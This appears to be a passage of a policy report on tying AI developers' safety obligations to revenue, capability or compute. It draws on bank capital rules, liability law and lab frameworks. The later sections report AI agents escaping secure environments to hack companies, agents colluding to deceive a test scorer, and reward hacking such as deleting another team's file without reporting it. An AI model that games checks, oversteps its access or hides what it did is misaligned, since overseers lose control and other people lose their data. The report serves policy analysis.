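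Banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower for the same company in the same year when those estimates determined capital requirements. That reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Actual losses on these loans were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates. This suggests that the banks knew how risky the loans were when they set the interest rates. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the required capital for loans under the new system would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher.

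The understatement was also larger at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain from it. But Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the risk estimate for an existing loan on the day it moved to the new system. The gap was largest for loans made after the reform. It therefore seems more likely that the models became less accurate once capital depended on them than that banks simply typed in lower numbers. Banks would have had less reason to include bad news and more reason to make loans whose risk the models understated.

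The large banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the smaller banks that did not. Behn and colleagues didn't assess whether the extra lending was worth the extra risk, and the reform could have had benefits their study leaves out.

Other evidence is more favorable to risk weights. *Risk and Risk Weights* (Korsgaard, 2019) looked at 48 large European banks in a 2018 stress test, in which banks projected their losses in a severe recession. The banks' average risk weights explained about half of the variation in projected credit losses. The banks made those projections themselves, possibly with the same models that produced their risk weights, so Korsgaard also compared the weights with the volatility of each bank's assets, estimated from share prices. Banks with lower weights had less volatile assets, but the weights predicted credit losses less well than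 volatility did, especially at banks that used their own models.

These findings are compatible. If every bank understated its risk by a quarter, risk weights would still rank the banks correctly and Korsgaard's correlations would be just as strong, but every bank would hold too little capital. For a rule meant to prevent disasters, getting the level of capital right matters more than ranking the banks correctly.

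### Simple ratios as a backstop

In a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that bank regulation had become too complicated, noting that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics. The first Basel agreement was 30 pages long and the third was 616. Among about 100 large international banks, they found that a simple leverage ratio (capital divided by total unweighted assets) was better than the risk-weighted ratio at separating banks that failed in the financial crisis from banks that survived.

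A complicated rule can fit past data closely and still predict badly, particularly when the data contain few crises. It also gives companies more ways to save money. In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) also favour simpler rules, such as leverage ratios, combined with high capital requirements.

A leverage ratio treats all assets alike, so a bank that needs $3 of capital for either $100 of government bonds or $100 of risky loans has a reason to choose the loans. Regulators therefore kept the risk weights and added two backstops. One is a minimum leverage ratio, which is 3% in the international rules. The other is an output floor, which stops a bank from using its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights give. The EU is phasing in its floor until 2030.

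Suppose the invented bank's own models put its risk-weighted assets at $30 billion instead of $60 billion. Ignoring differences between types of capital, the rules would require:

| Rule | Calculation | Capital needed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 8% of 60 | 4.80 |
| Bank's own models | 8% of 30 | 2.40 |
| Leverage ratio | 3% of 100 | 3.00 |
| Output floor | 8% of 72.5% of 60 | 3.48 |

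A bank that uses its own models must meet the highest of the last three figures, $3.48 billion. Without the backstops, it could halve its requirement by changing its estimates.

Three US agencies, including the OCC, now propose to go further. The OCC's bulletin *Regulatory Capital* (2026) describes a single standard calculation for the largest banks, with capital for operational risk based on business volume. Banks would no longer use their own models for credit or operational risk, but could still use them for trading risk, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*.

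Regulators could eventually check banks' risk estimates against actual defaults, but they still found that they couldn't rely on companies to measure their own risk when a lower figure saved money. An AI rule that let developers estimate their own chance of causing a catastrophe would probably work worse, because regulators would have no comparable record to check the estimates against.

### Companies that can't pay

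A bank's capital requirement protects other people partly by putting more of the owners' money at risk. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) explains why this matters. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Such a company spends too little on prevention and has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, every $1 million of yearly safety spending halves that chance. A company that had to pay for all the damage would minimize its total costs by spending about $6.1 million a year, which lowers the chance to about one in 690,000. A company worth only $50 billion does best by spending $1.8 million, which leaves the chance at about one in 35,000. The remaining risk is 20 times as high because the damage is 20 times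 what the company can pay. Each doubling of the damage calls for another $1 million of spending, so the relationship is logarithmic, like the bank surcharge.

Negligence law narrows the gap, because a company that takes all the required precautions owes nothing. In this example, any company worth more than about $370 billion would rather spend the $6.1 million than risk liability. Some AI developers may be worth that much, but their market value would probably collapse in the same disaster that produced the claims.

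In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers buy liability insurance and pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless.

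Before any safety spending, the company in the example expects to pay only $5 million of the $100 million in expected damage each year. Suppose the same failure causes a near miss in one year out of 100. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion for each near miss would add the missing $95 million a year, and the company could afford them. If near misses happened once in 1,000 years, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, which is more than the company has.

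Weil's proposal therefore depends on near misses being much more common than disasters. That seems plausible for misuse, where many people try and most fail, but less so for a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage. The proposal also gives developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would need incident-reporting rules and whistleblower protections. Even so, it is one of the few ways for a court to act on catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens.

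A government could instead make developers hold capital or post a bond, which they would lose if they caused serious harm. This would work, but it can be a very expensive way to get a small increase in safety spending. If the company in the example posted a bond that raised the amount it could lose from $50 billion to $200 billion, it would choose to spend another $2 million a year on safety. If locking up each dollar costs the company one cent a year, the extra $150 billion would cost $1.5 billion a year. A regulator that already knew about the safeguard could require it directly. A bond makes more sense when the developer knows which precautions work and the regulator does not.

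Insurance ties up less money because an insurer can use the same capital to back many unrelated policies. If the insurer can see the developer's safeguards, it can charge less when they are better, which would give the developer in the example a reason to spend the full $6.1 million. If the insurer can't see them, compulsory insurance can make the developer less careful, as Shavell (2005) showed, because the developer pays the same premium however careless it is and no longer has its own money at stake.

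### What insurers will cover

Insurers have become more willing to cover ordinary AI mistakes but less willing to include AI in their general policies. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began to offer cover, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI product performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, so customers must pass tests to get cover.

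Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could bear a loss of about $400 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

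Insuring AI raises the correlation problem that Solvency II addresses. An insurer with 10,000 unrelated policies can predict its total claims fairly well. But if all its customers use the same model and that model fails, they could all claim at once, as if the insurer had written one enormous policy.

The cover available is also tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. $300 million would pay for only 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster. By Aon's estimate, the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had combined capital of a little over $700 billion in 2025, so even together they couldn't pay for a disaster of that size.

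US law addresses the same problem in nuclear power. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion, and the law caps liability at that total. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and advise them on preventing losses. The shared fund would also give each developer a financial reason to watch its competitors. But a limit on liability brings back the judgment-proof problem for losses above the limit, so developers would also have to follow safety rules, as nuclear operators do.

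### What capital can't undo

A bank's capital can prevent wider damage, but an AI developer's capital can't contain a disaster in the same way. A bank with enough capital absorbs its losses and stays open, so depositors keep their money and panic doesn't spread to other banks. If an AI system helps someone release a dangerous virus, the developer's capital does nothing to stop the virus. It can compensate some victims afterwards, but it can't bring anyone back to life, and after a large enough disaster there might be no working courts to award the money.

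For a catastrophe, a capital requirement is useful only if it changes what the developer does beforehand, which it can do if the requirement falls as the developer becomes safer. Suppose a developer has to hold $10 billion, and this costs it 5% a year, or $500 million. If a new safeguard would persuade the regulator to lower the requirement by a fifth, the developer would save $100 million a year. It therefore has a reason to buy the safeguard if the annual cost is lower than that. The incentive exists even if the developer never pays out the capital. The Federal Reserve similarly says that capital surcharges encourage the largest banks to shrink.

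Most of this benefit disappears if the requirement is the same for careful and careless developers. The rule would still keep out companies that can't raise the money, which might reduce the number of dangerous models, but it would favour rich developers over safe ones. Developer C, with revenue of $300 million, probably couldn't raise $10 billion, whereas Developer A could, whatever its safeguards.

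An effective capital rule therefore needs a measure of risk that developers can't easily manipulate. The German study is a reason not to use developers' own estimates. Standard risk weights are a better model, because the regulator sets them for broad categories that an examiner can check. The nearest equivalent for AI would be categories based on a model's capabilities and safeguards.

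## Obligations that rise with model capability

AI companies already sort their models into such categories. They list abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, test each new model for them, and plan stronger safeguards for any model that has one. The level of ability at which the stronger safeguards should apply is called a capability threshold.

The case for tying obligations to capability is clearest for Developer B, which has the strongest model but would owe nothing under a revenue rule. B or a regulator could test this month whether the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, before any amateur could use it. Capability rules are also cheap for developers whose models can't do much harm. A company earning $40 billion a year from a model that shows none of the dangerous abilities it is tested for would owe only the cost of the tests.

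Obligations tied to capability depend on tests finding what a model can do. Testers who make little effort may miss an ability that customers discover within a week, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it.

### From microbes to models

The idea comes from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. US health agencies sort this work into four biosafety levels. Harmless strains of E. coli are at level 1, where an open bench and a sink for washing hands are enough. Tuberculosis bacteria normally require level 3, with restricted access and air that flows into the laboratory rather than out. Ebola requires level 4, where staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The requirements depend on the microbe, so a poor laboratory needs the same equipment for Ebola as a rich one.

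In September 2023, Anthropic adapted biosafety levels into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic wanted risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Such frameworks later became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

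The analogy with biosafety levels is imperfect because a microbiologist usually knows which organism is involved before choosing a laboratory, while a developer learns what a model can do only by training it. Biosafety levels also depend on how a microbe spreads and whether a treatment exists, so they are closer to a measure of risk than a test of capability alone is.

### One ability in three frameworks

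OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are similar to Anthropic's policy. All three include a threshold for models that help people without expert training make biological weapons. The table shows this threshold in Anthropic's policy before 2026, OpenAI's April 2025 revision and Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision.

| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
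|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for someone with a basic technical background in making and using such a weapon | ASL-3: stronger barriers to misuse and stronger protection of the weights against theft |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological threat (the "High" level) | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release, and tighter security |
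| Google DeepMind | Enough help for people with low or medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | A reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable before release, and tighter security |

The wording of a capability threshold affects what a company has to assess. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. If it instead compared each model with the one before, ten models in a row could each raise an amateur's chance of success by 10% without any single step looking significant, though together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so the company can't rely on a test score alone and has to consider who would use the model and how.

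OpenAI has a second threshold, "Critical", for models that could help an expert develop a new kind of biological threat or could make one without human help. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. So when OpenAI suspected in 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the suspicion affected work inside the company long before any customer was involved.

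In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model had crossed the capability threshold for them. It did so because it couldn't rule that out. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, as British safety law and the GDPR do. It also means that poor tests lead to more safeguards instead of fewer, at least for a company that follows its policy in good faith.

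None of the three companies attaches a sum of money, a number of staff or a share of compute to a threshold. The resources required depend on the safeguards and on how the company uses the model. If filters against misuse add 5% to the compute needed to run a model, a company that uses 60 units to serve customers needs 3 more. Developer B, whose own staff might use 2 units, needs 0.1 more. The burden would be far greater for Developer C, which lets anyone download its weights. Users could remove the filters from their copies, and protecting the weights against theft would be pointless. C could meet a standard like ASL-3 only by not releasing its next model's weights, which would mean giving up the way it does business.

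An obligation that doesn't specify how much to spend lets a company switch to cheaper safeguards, as negligence law does, but it also sets no limit on what the company may have to spend. If nobody knows how to make a model with a certain ability safe, the company can comply only by stopping, however much that costs.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model only if either the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed with a further assessment that the model needed nothing stronger.

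Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans. It also adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Notes on the ASLs, which used to be the core of the policy, are now in another appendix. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps this structure. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

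Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company also argued that tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped, and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards planned for higher levels, such as protection against theft by the most capable governments.

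The argument about competition depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 2% chance. If only the first company to build such a model can cause the catastrophe, and the careful developer is ahead, its pause raises the risk from 1% to 2% by letting the rival build first. If each model adds its own risk, the pause lowers the total from about 3% to 2%. The first case seems closer to a race towards an AI system that takes control of its own development. The second seems closer to biological misuse, where every model that can help terrorists gives them another chance to succeed. A company could therefore reasonably keep a strict pause for some thresholds and relax it for others.

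Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that he found the change understandable but worried about losing a clear tripwire. Without one, danger can grow a little with each model, and the company may never reach a point where it has to stop. Risk reports offer some protection, especially if outsiders review them, but Anthropic still has to decide what to do about the risks they describe. Under the old policy, it had made that decision in advance, before it had a finished model and customers waiting for it.

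OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar exception that let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Voluntary thresholds therefore tend to be only as strict as the safeguards of the least careful serious competitor, which is a good reason to put thresholds into law.

### Training compute in EU and US law

Legislators need a test that a developer can apply without arguing over what counts as significant help for an amateur. The EU and the US states have mostly chosen a threshold based on compute, which is known early and easy to express as a number.

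The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model lacks those capabilities. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results, training data and number of users. These two exceptions make the duties depend on capability rather than on compute alone. A developer that wants to avoid the duties must provide evidence about its model, which it can obtain more easily than anyone else.

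California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations and does not let developers argue that a model above it should be exempt. The count includes later training as well as the first run. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 2 × 10^25 to improve the model afterwards, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

This threshold may already be too high to cover many of the strongest models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that training most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If those figures include all later training, most of these models would not count as frontier models in California.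 Anthropic remains covered as long as it has trained one model above the threshold, but it must publish reports only on new models above it.

Lowering a compute threshold helps only for a while. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and would fall below even the EU's threshold in three. A threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger therefore has to fall over time, while one meant to pick out the few leading developers probably has to rise.

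### Adding revenue or research spending

California's SB 53 imposes its full set of duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same revenue and compute thresholds as SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

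A company like Developer B, which spends $3 billion a year on research, would easily have met the training-cost threshold, but it doesn't meet the amendment's revenue threshold. In California, B would also avoid the duty to manage catastrophic risks from using a model internally, which applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That duty would matter most for B because only its staff use its model.

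Illinois has enacted a third state law, SB 315. In September 2026, legislators behind the three laws called on AI companies to agree on a joint way to pace development, with independent verification. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. They did not see it as a replacement for legislation, but they did not think their own laws were enough.

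In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, and in the same week OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would replace state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint line by line. OpenAI proposed a compulsory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk" or the threshold at which the rules apply to a company. Khan points out that nobody can tell whether such a plan protects start-ups or established companies until someone sets the threshold and decides who pays.

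A few days later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made a more specific proposal. Its rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The government could block dangerous models, and fines would depend on worldwide revenue.

The compute test excludes companies that only use other people's models. Counting only revenue from AI excludes a supermarket chain that trains a model as an experiment. The research test covers Developer B, which every revenue test misses. Developer C, with revenue of $300 million, would still be exempt unless investors paid for more than $1 billion of research a year. This is a serious gap because C's model is close to the frontier and anyone can download it. The combined test is better than SB 53's, but its minimum company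 size still exempts some developers that a capability rule should cover.

SB 53 uses compute and revenue only to determine which companies it covers. Each covered company chooses the capability thresholds in its own framework, and can revise them if it publishes the new version with a justification. A company that weakens its framework, as Anthropic arguably did, therefore also weakens its legal duty.

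### Limits based on perplexity

A threshold also has the problem that obligations don't change until a model crosses it. Two proposals from November 2026 instead use a continuous measure of capability.

The first comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before each token, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gives probability p to the token that does come next. Averaging over N tokens gives the loss, L, and from that the perplexity:

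L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. OpenAI has used the score privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The table converts some of its losses to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

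| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What happened there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Models began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The differences look small, but they came with significant new abilities. Pachocki also admits not knowing what the next abilities will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). This uncertainty is the best argument for using perplexity. A test for help with biological weapons can't detect a danger nobody has thought of, whereas perplexity falls as a model gets better at prediction in general. Perplexity also reflects gains from better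 methods or data, which a count of operations misses. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which would make ordinary capability tests less reliable.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies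 respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Such a rule requires companies to achieve a safety result rather than spend a set amount. A company that reaches a limit without the necessary monitoring must wait, however much it has spent. Anthropic originally made a similar promise to pause, but under this rule all the leading developers would make the promise together, which removes Anthropic's main reason for dropping its own.

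Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of the company's own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that it has three drawbacks as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies can easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

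OpenAI's models are good evidence for the first objection. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 had much more reinforcement learning and scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) observes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, it would have allowed most of the progress of those years, including the first models that reason at length before answering.

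A company can game the measure simply by changing how its models divide text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 96. If the first model splits the passage into 120 tokens, its loss is 0.8 per token. If the second splits it into 160, its loss is 0.6 per token, which makes it look far more advanced even though the two are equally good. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

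Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that problem, but the companies' scores still wouldn't be comparable, because each company tests on its own private code. An outside evaluator could keep a secret set of texts and run every company's models on it. That seems feasible, though the evaluator would need access to models straight after pretraining and would have to make sure the texts had not leaked into anyone's training data.

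The third objection is harder to answer. If companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put their money into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The worry is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores and can teach it to cheat if cheating works. But Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements", so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit on loss alone. Limiting both loss and tested abilities would close the most obvious loophole.

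Choosing the numbers would still be difficult. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text. A developer can therefore use loss to tell that its next model will be much stronger than the last, but not yet whether it will be dangerous.

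### A quarter of compute at 205 points

The second proposal is the only one that ties a share of compute directly to capability. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, wants AI companies to commit to using 25% of their compute for safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a growing share after that. The ECI, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score.

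The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20% to 30% of the cost of building a plant. The 205 points come from asking when an AI disaster could be as bad as the worst nuclear one. The post puts the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion and that from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at about $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the theft, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. The post then assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Taking $4.5 billion for the theft, the calculation can be reconstructed as follows:

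| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much worse Chernobyl was | 700 ÷ 4.5 | 156 times |
| Doublings needed to get there | log₂(156) | 7.3 |
| Points needed | 7.3 × 5 | 36 |
| Threshold | 169 + 36 | 205 |

The threshold changes little with the estimate of the theft. It would be 208 with $3 billion and 203 with $6 billion. The threshold depends much more on the assumption about how fast danger doubles. It would be 242 if danger doubled every ten points and 191 if it doubled every three.

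That assumption has little support, as ptd admits, calling it "heavily simplified and inaccurate". It comes from a past relationship between the ECI and METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. A five-point rise in the ECI used to accompany a doubling of the time horizon. But a model with a two-day time horizon isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with a one-day horizon. It might be no more dangerous, or it might for the first time be able to finish an attack that would take a skilled person a day and a half.

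The starting point is weak too. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest public model when the theft happened, but the thieves may not have used or needed it. The largest loss so far is also a poor guide to the largest loss a model could cause. The comparison with nuclear power pairs Chernobyl's $700 billion in damage with a plant that devotes a quarter of its cost to safety, which Chernobyl had not done. Its safeguards were unusually weak because its reactor lacked the full containment building that most Western plants have.

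The share can't rise in proportion to danger for long. If it doubled whenever the assumed danger did, it would be 50% at 210 points and 100% at 215. At 169 points, it would be only 0.17%, far below the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety in July 2026. Any workable schedule has to start higher and rise more slowly, so someone has to choose its shape for reasons other than proportionality. The title also doesn't specify whether the quarter applies to all compute or only to research compute.

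The post doesn't present 25% as sufficient. It cites a forecast that AI will match or exceed the best human experts at about 210 points, and says that asking for only a quarter of compute just before then "seems like a bad joke" compared with stricter plans. The full share would apply from five points below that level, which is one doubling in the post's terms. If a doubling took four months, companies would spend four months at the full share before such systems arrived.

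One of those stricter plans, an option in AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, also limits how companies use the compute they don't spend on safety. They must use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that outsiders can inspect, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Under ptd's proposal, companies also give 25% to safety but can use up to 75% to make models more capable. A company whose compute tripled in a year could give a quarter of it to safety and still have more than twice as much for everything else as it had in total the year before. The proposal is less demanding because ptd thinks companies might accept it and would then have a commitment to build on.

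## Which basis tracks catastrophic AI risk

The 205-point proposal depends on the assumption that danger doubles with every five points of capability. A revenue rule depends on a similar assumption about sales, and a compute threshold depends on one about training compute. Evidence from 2026 allows a rough check of all three assumptions.

It helps to split the yearly expected loss from a model into five numbers:

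expected loss = n × t × a × m × L

Here n is the number of occasions each year when a person or an AI agent could use the model to start a catastrophe, and it depends on who has access to the model. The model's tendency, t, is the share of those occasions when it complies with the request or makes the attempt on its own. Its ability, a, is the chance that it could complete the attempt, m is the share of attempts that would otherwise succeed that the safeguards miss, and L is the size of the loss.

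The formula is an accounting device, not a theory of how disasters happen. Nobody knows its five values, and they aren't independent, since a model that gets better at hacking probably also gets better at evading its monitors. But the formula shows how a basis can measure one factor correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of risk. If a model's ability doubles while its safeguards let through a tenth as many attempts, the expected loss falls by 80%, but a capability rule would require more safety investment.

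### Revenue and the strongest models

Revenue doesn't appear in the formula. A revenue rule could still work if the companies with the highest revenue also had the most dangerous models, but the match is poor. Epoch AI's capability index gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 points, and the score would be the same if OpenAI gave the model away. When Bommasani and colleagues listed noteworthy frontier models in March 2025, they included both DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0, despite the enormous difference in the two companies' sales. Amazon, which had revenue of $514 billion in 2022, was absent. The list only gave examples, so Amazon's absence is weak evidence about its models. Still, a rule of 5% of total revenue would have required nearly $26 billion from Amazon in 2022, mostly because of its sales outside AI.

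Counting only AI revenue would fix the Amazon problem but still miss models that a company keeps for itself. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. OpenAI earned nothing when about 1,200 of its agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive a hacking test's automatic scorer (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

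Companies with customers also use their own models heavily in-house. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models do much of its research and engineering, and that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company adds to its production software. An agent with that access has many opportunities to do damage. Developer B, which has no customers, could easily have a larger n than a company with millions of them.

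Open-weight models also separate revenue from use, because people who have downloaded a model can run it as often as they like without paying the developer. Since users can remove the safeguards, m may be close to 1.

### Revenue as a rough count of users

The best argument for revenue is that it partly measures n, since a company with more paying customers probably has more who want to do harm. The argument is even stronger for everyday failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because these happen at a fairly steady rate per task.

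Revenue stops tracking use when prices change. A company that sells 100 million agent tasks at $10 each has revenue of $1 billion. If it cuts the price to $2 and sells 400 million tasks, its revenue falls to $800 million while its users have four times as many chances to cause harm. AI prices fall often enough for this to be a real problem. A regulator interested in use would do better to count users, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms, or to count tasks.

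### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Capability rules cover a but usually leave out t. Some of the best public evidence on t comes from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task properly. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

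| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

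The highest cheating rate in the table is almost 80 times the lowest. The most capable models don't have the highest rates, so a capability test would have been a poor guide to this kind of behaviour. Revenue would have been no better, since Google's two models have very different rates. The small differences mean less, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 (1.2% to 7.8%) is nearly wide enough to include both GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon.

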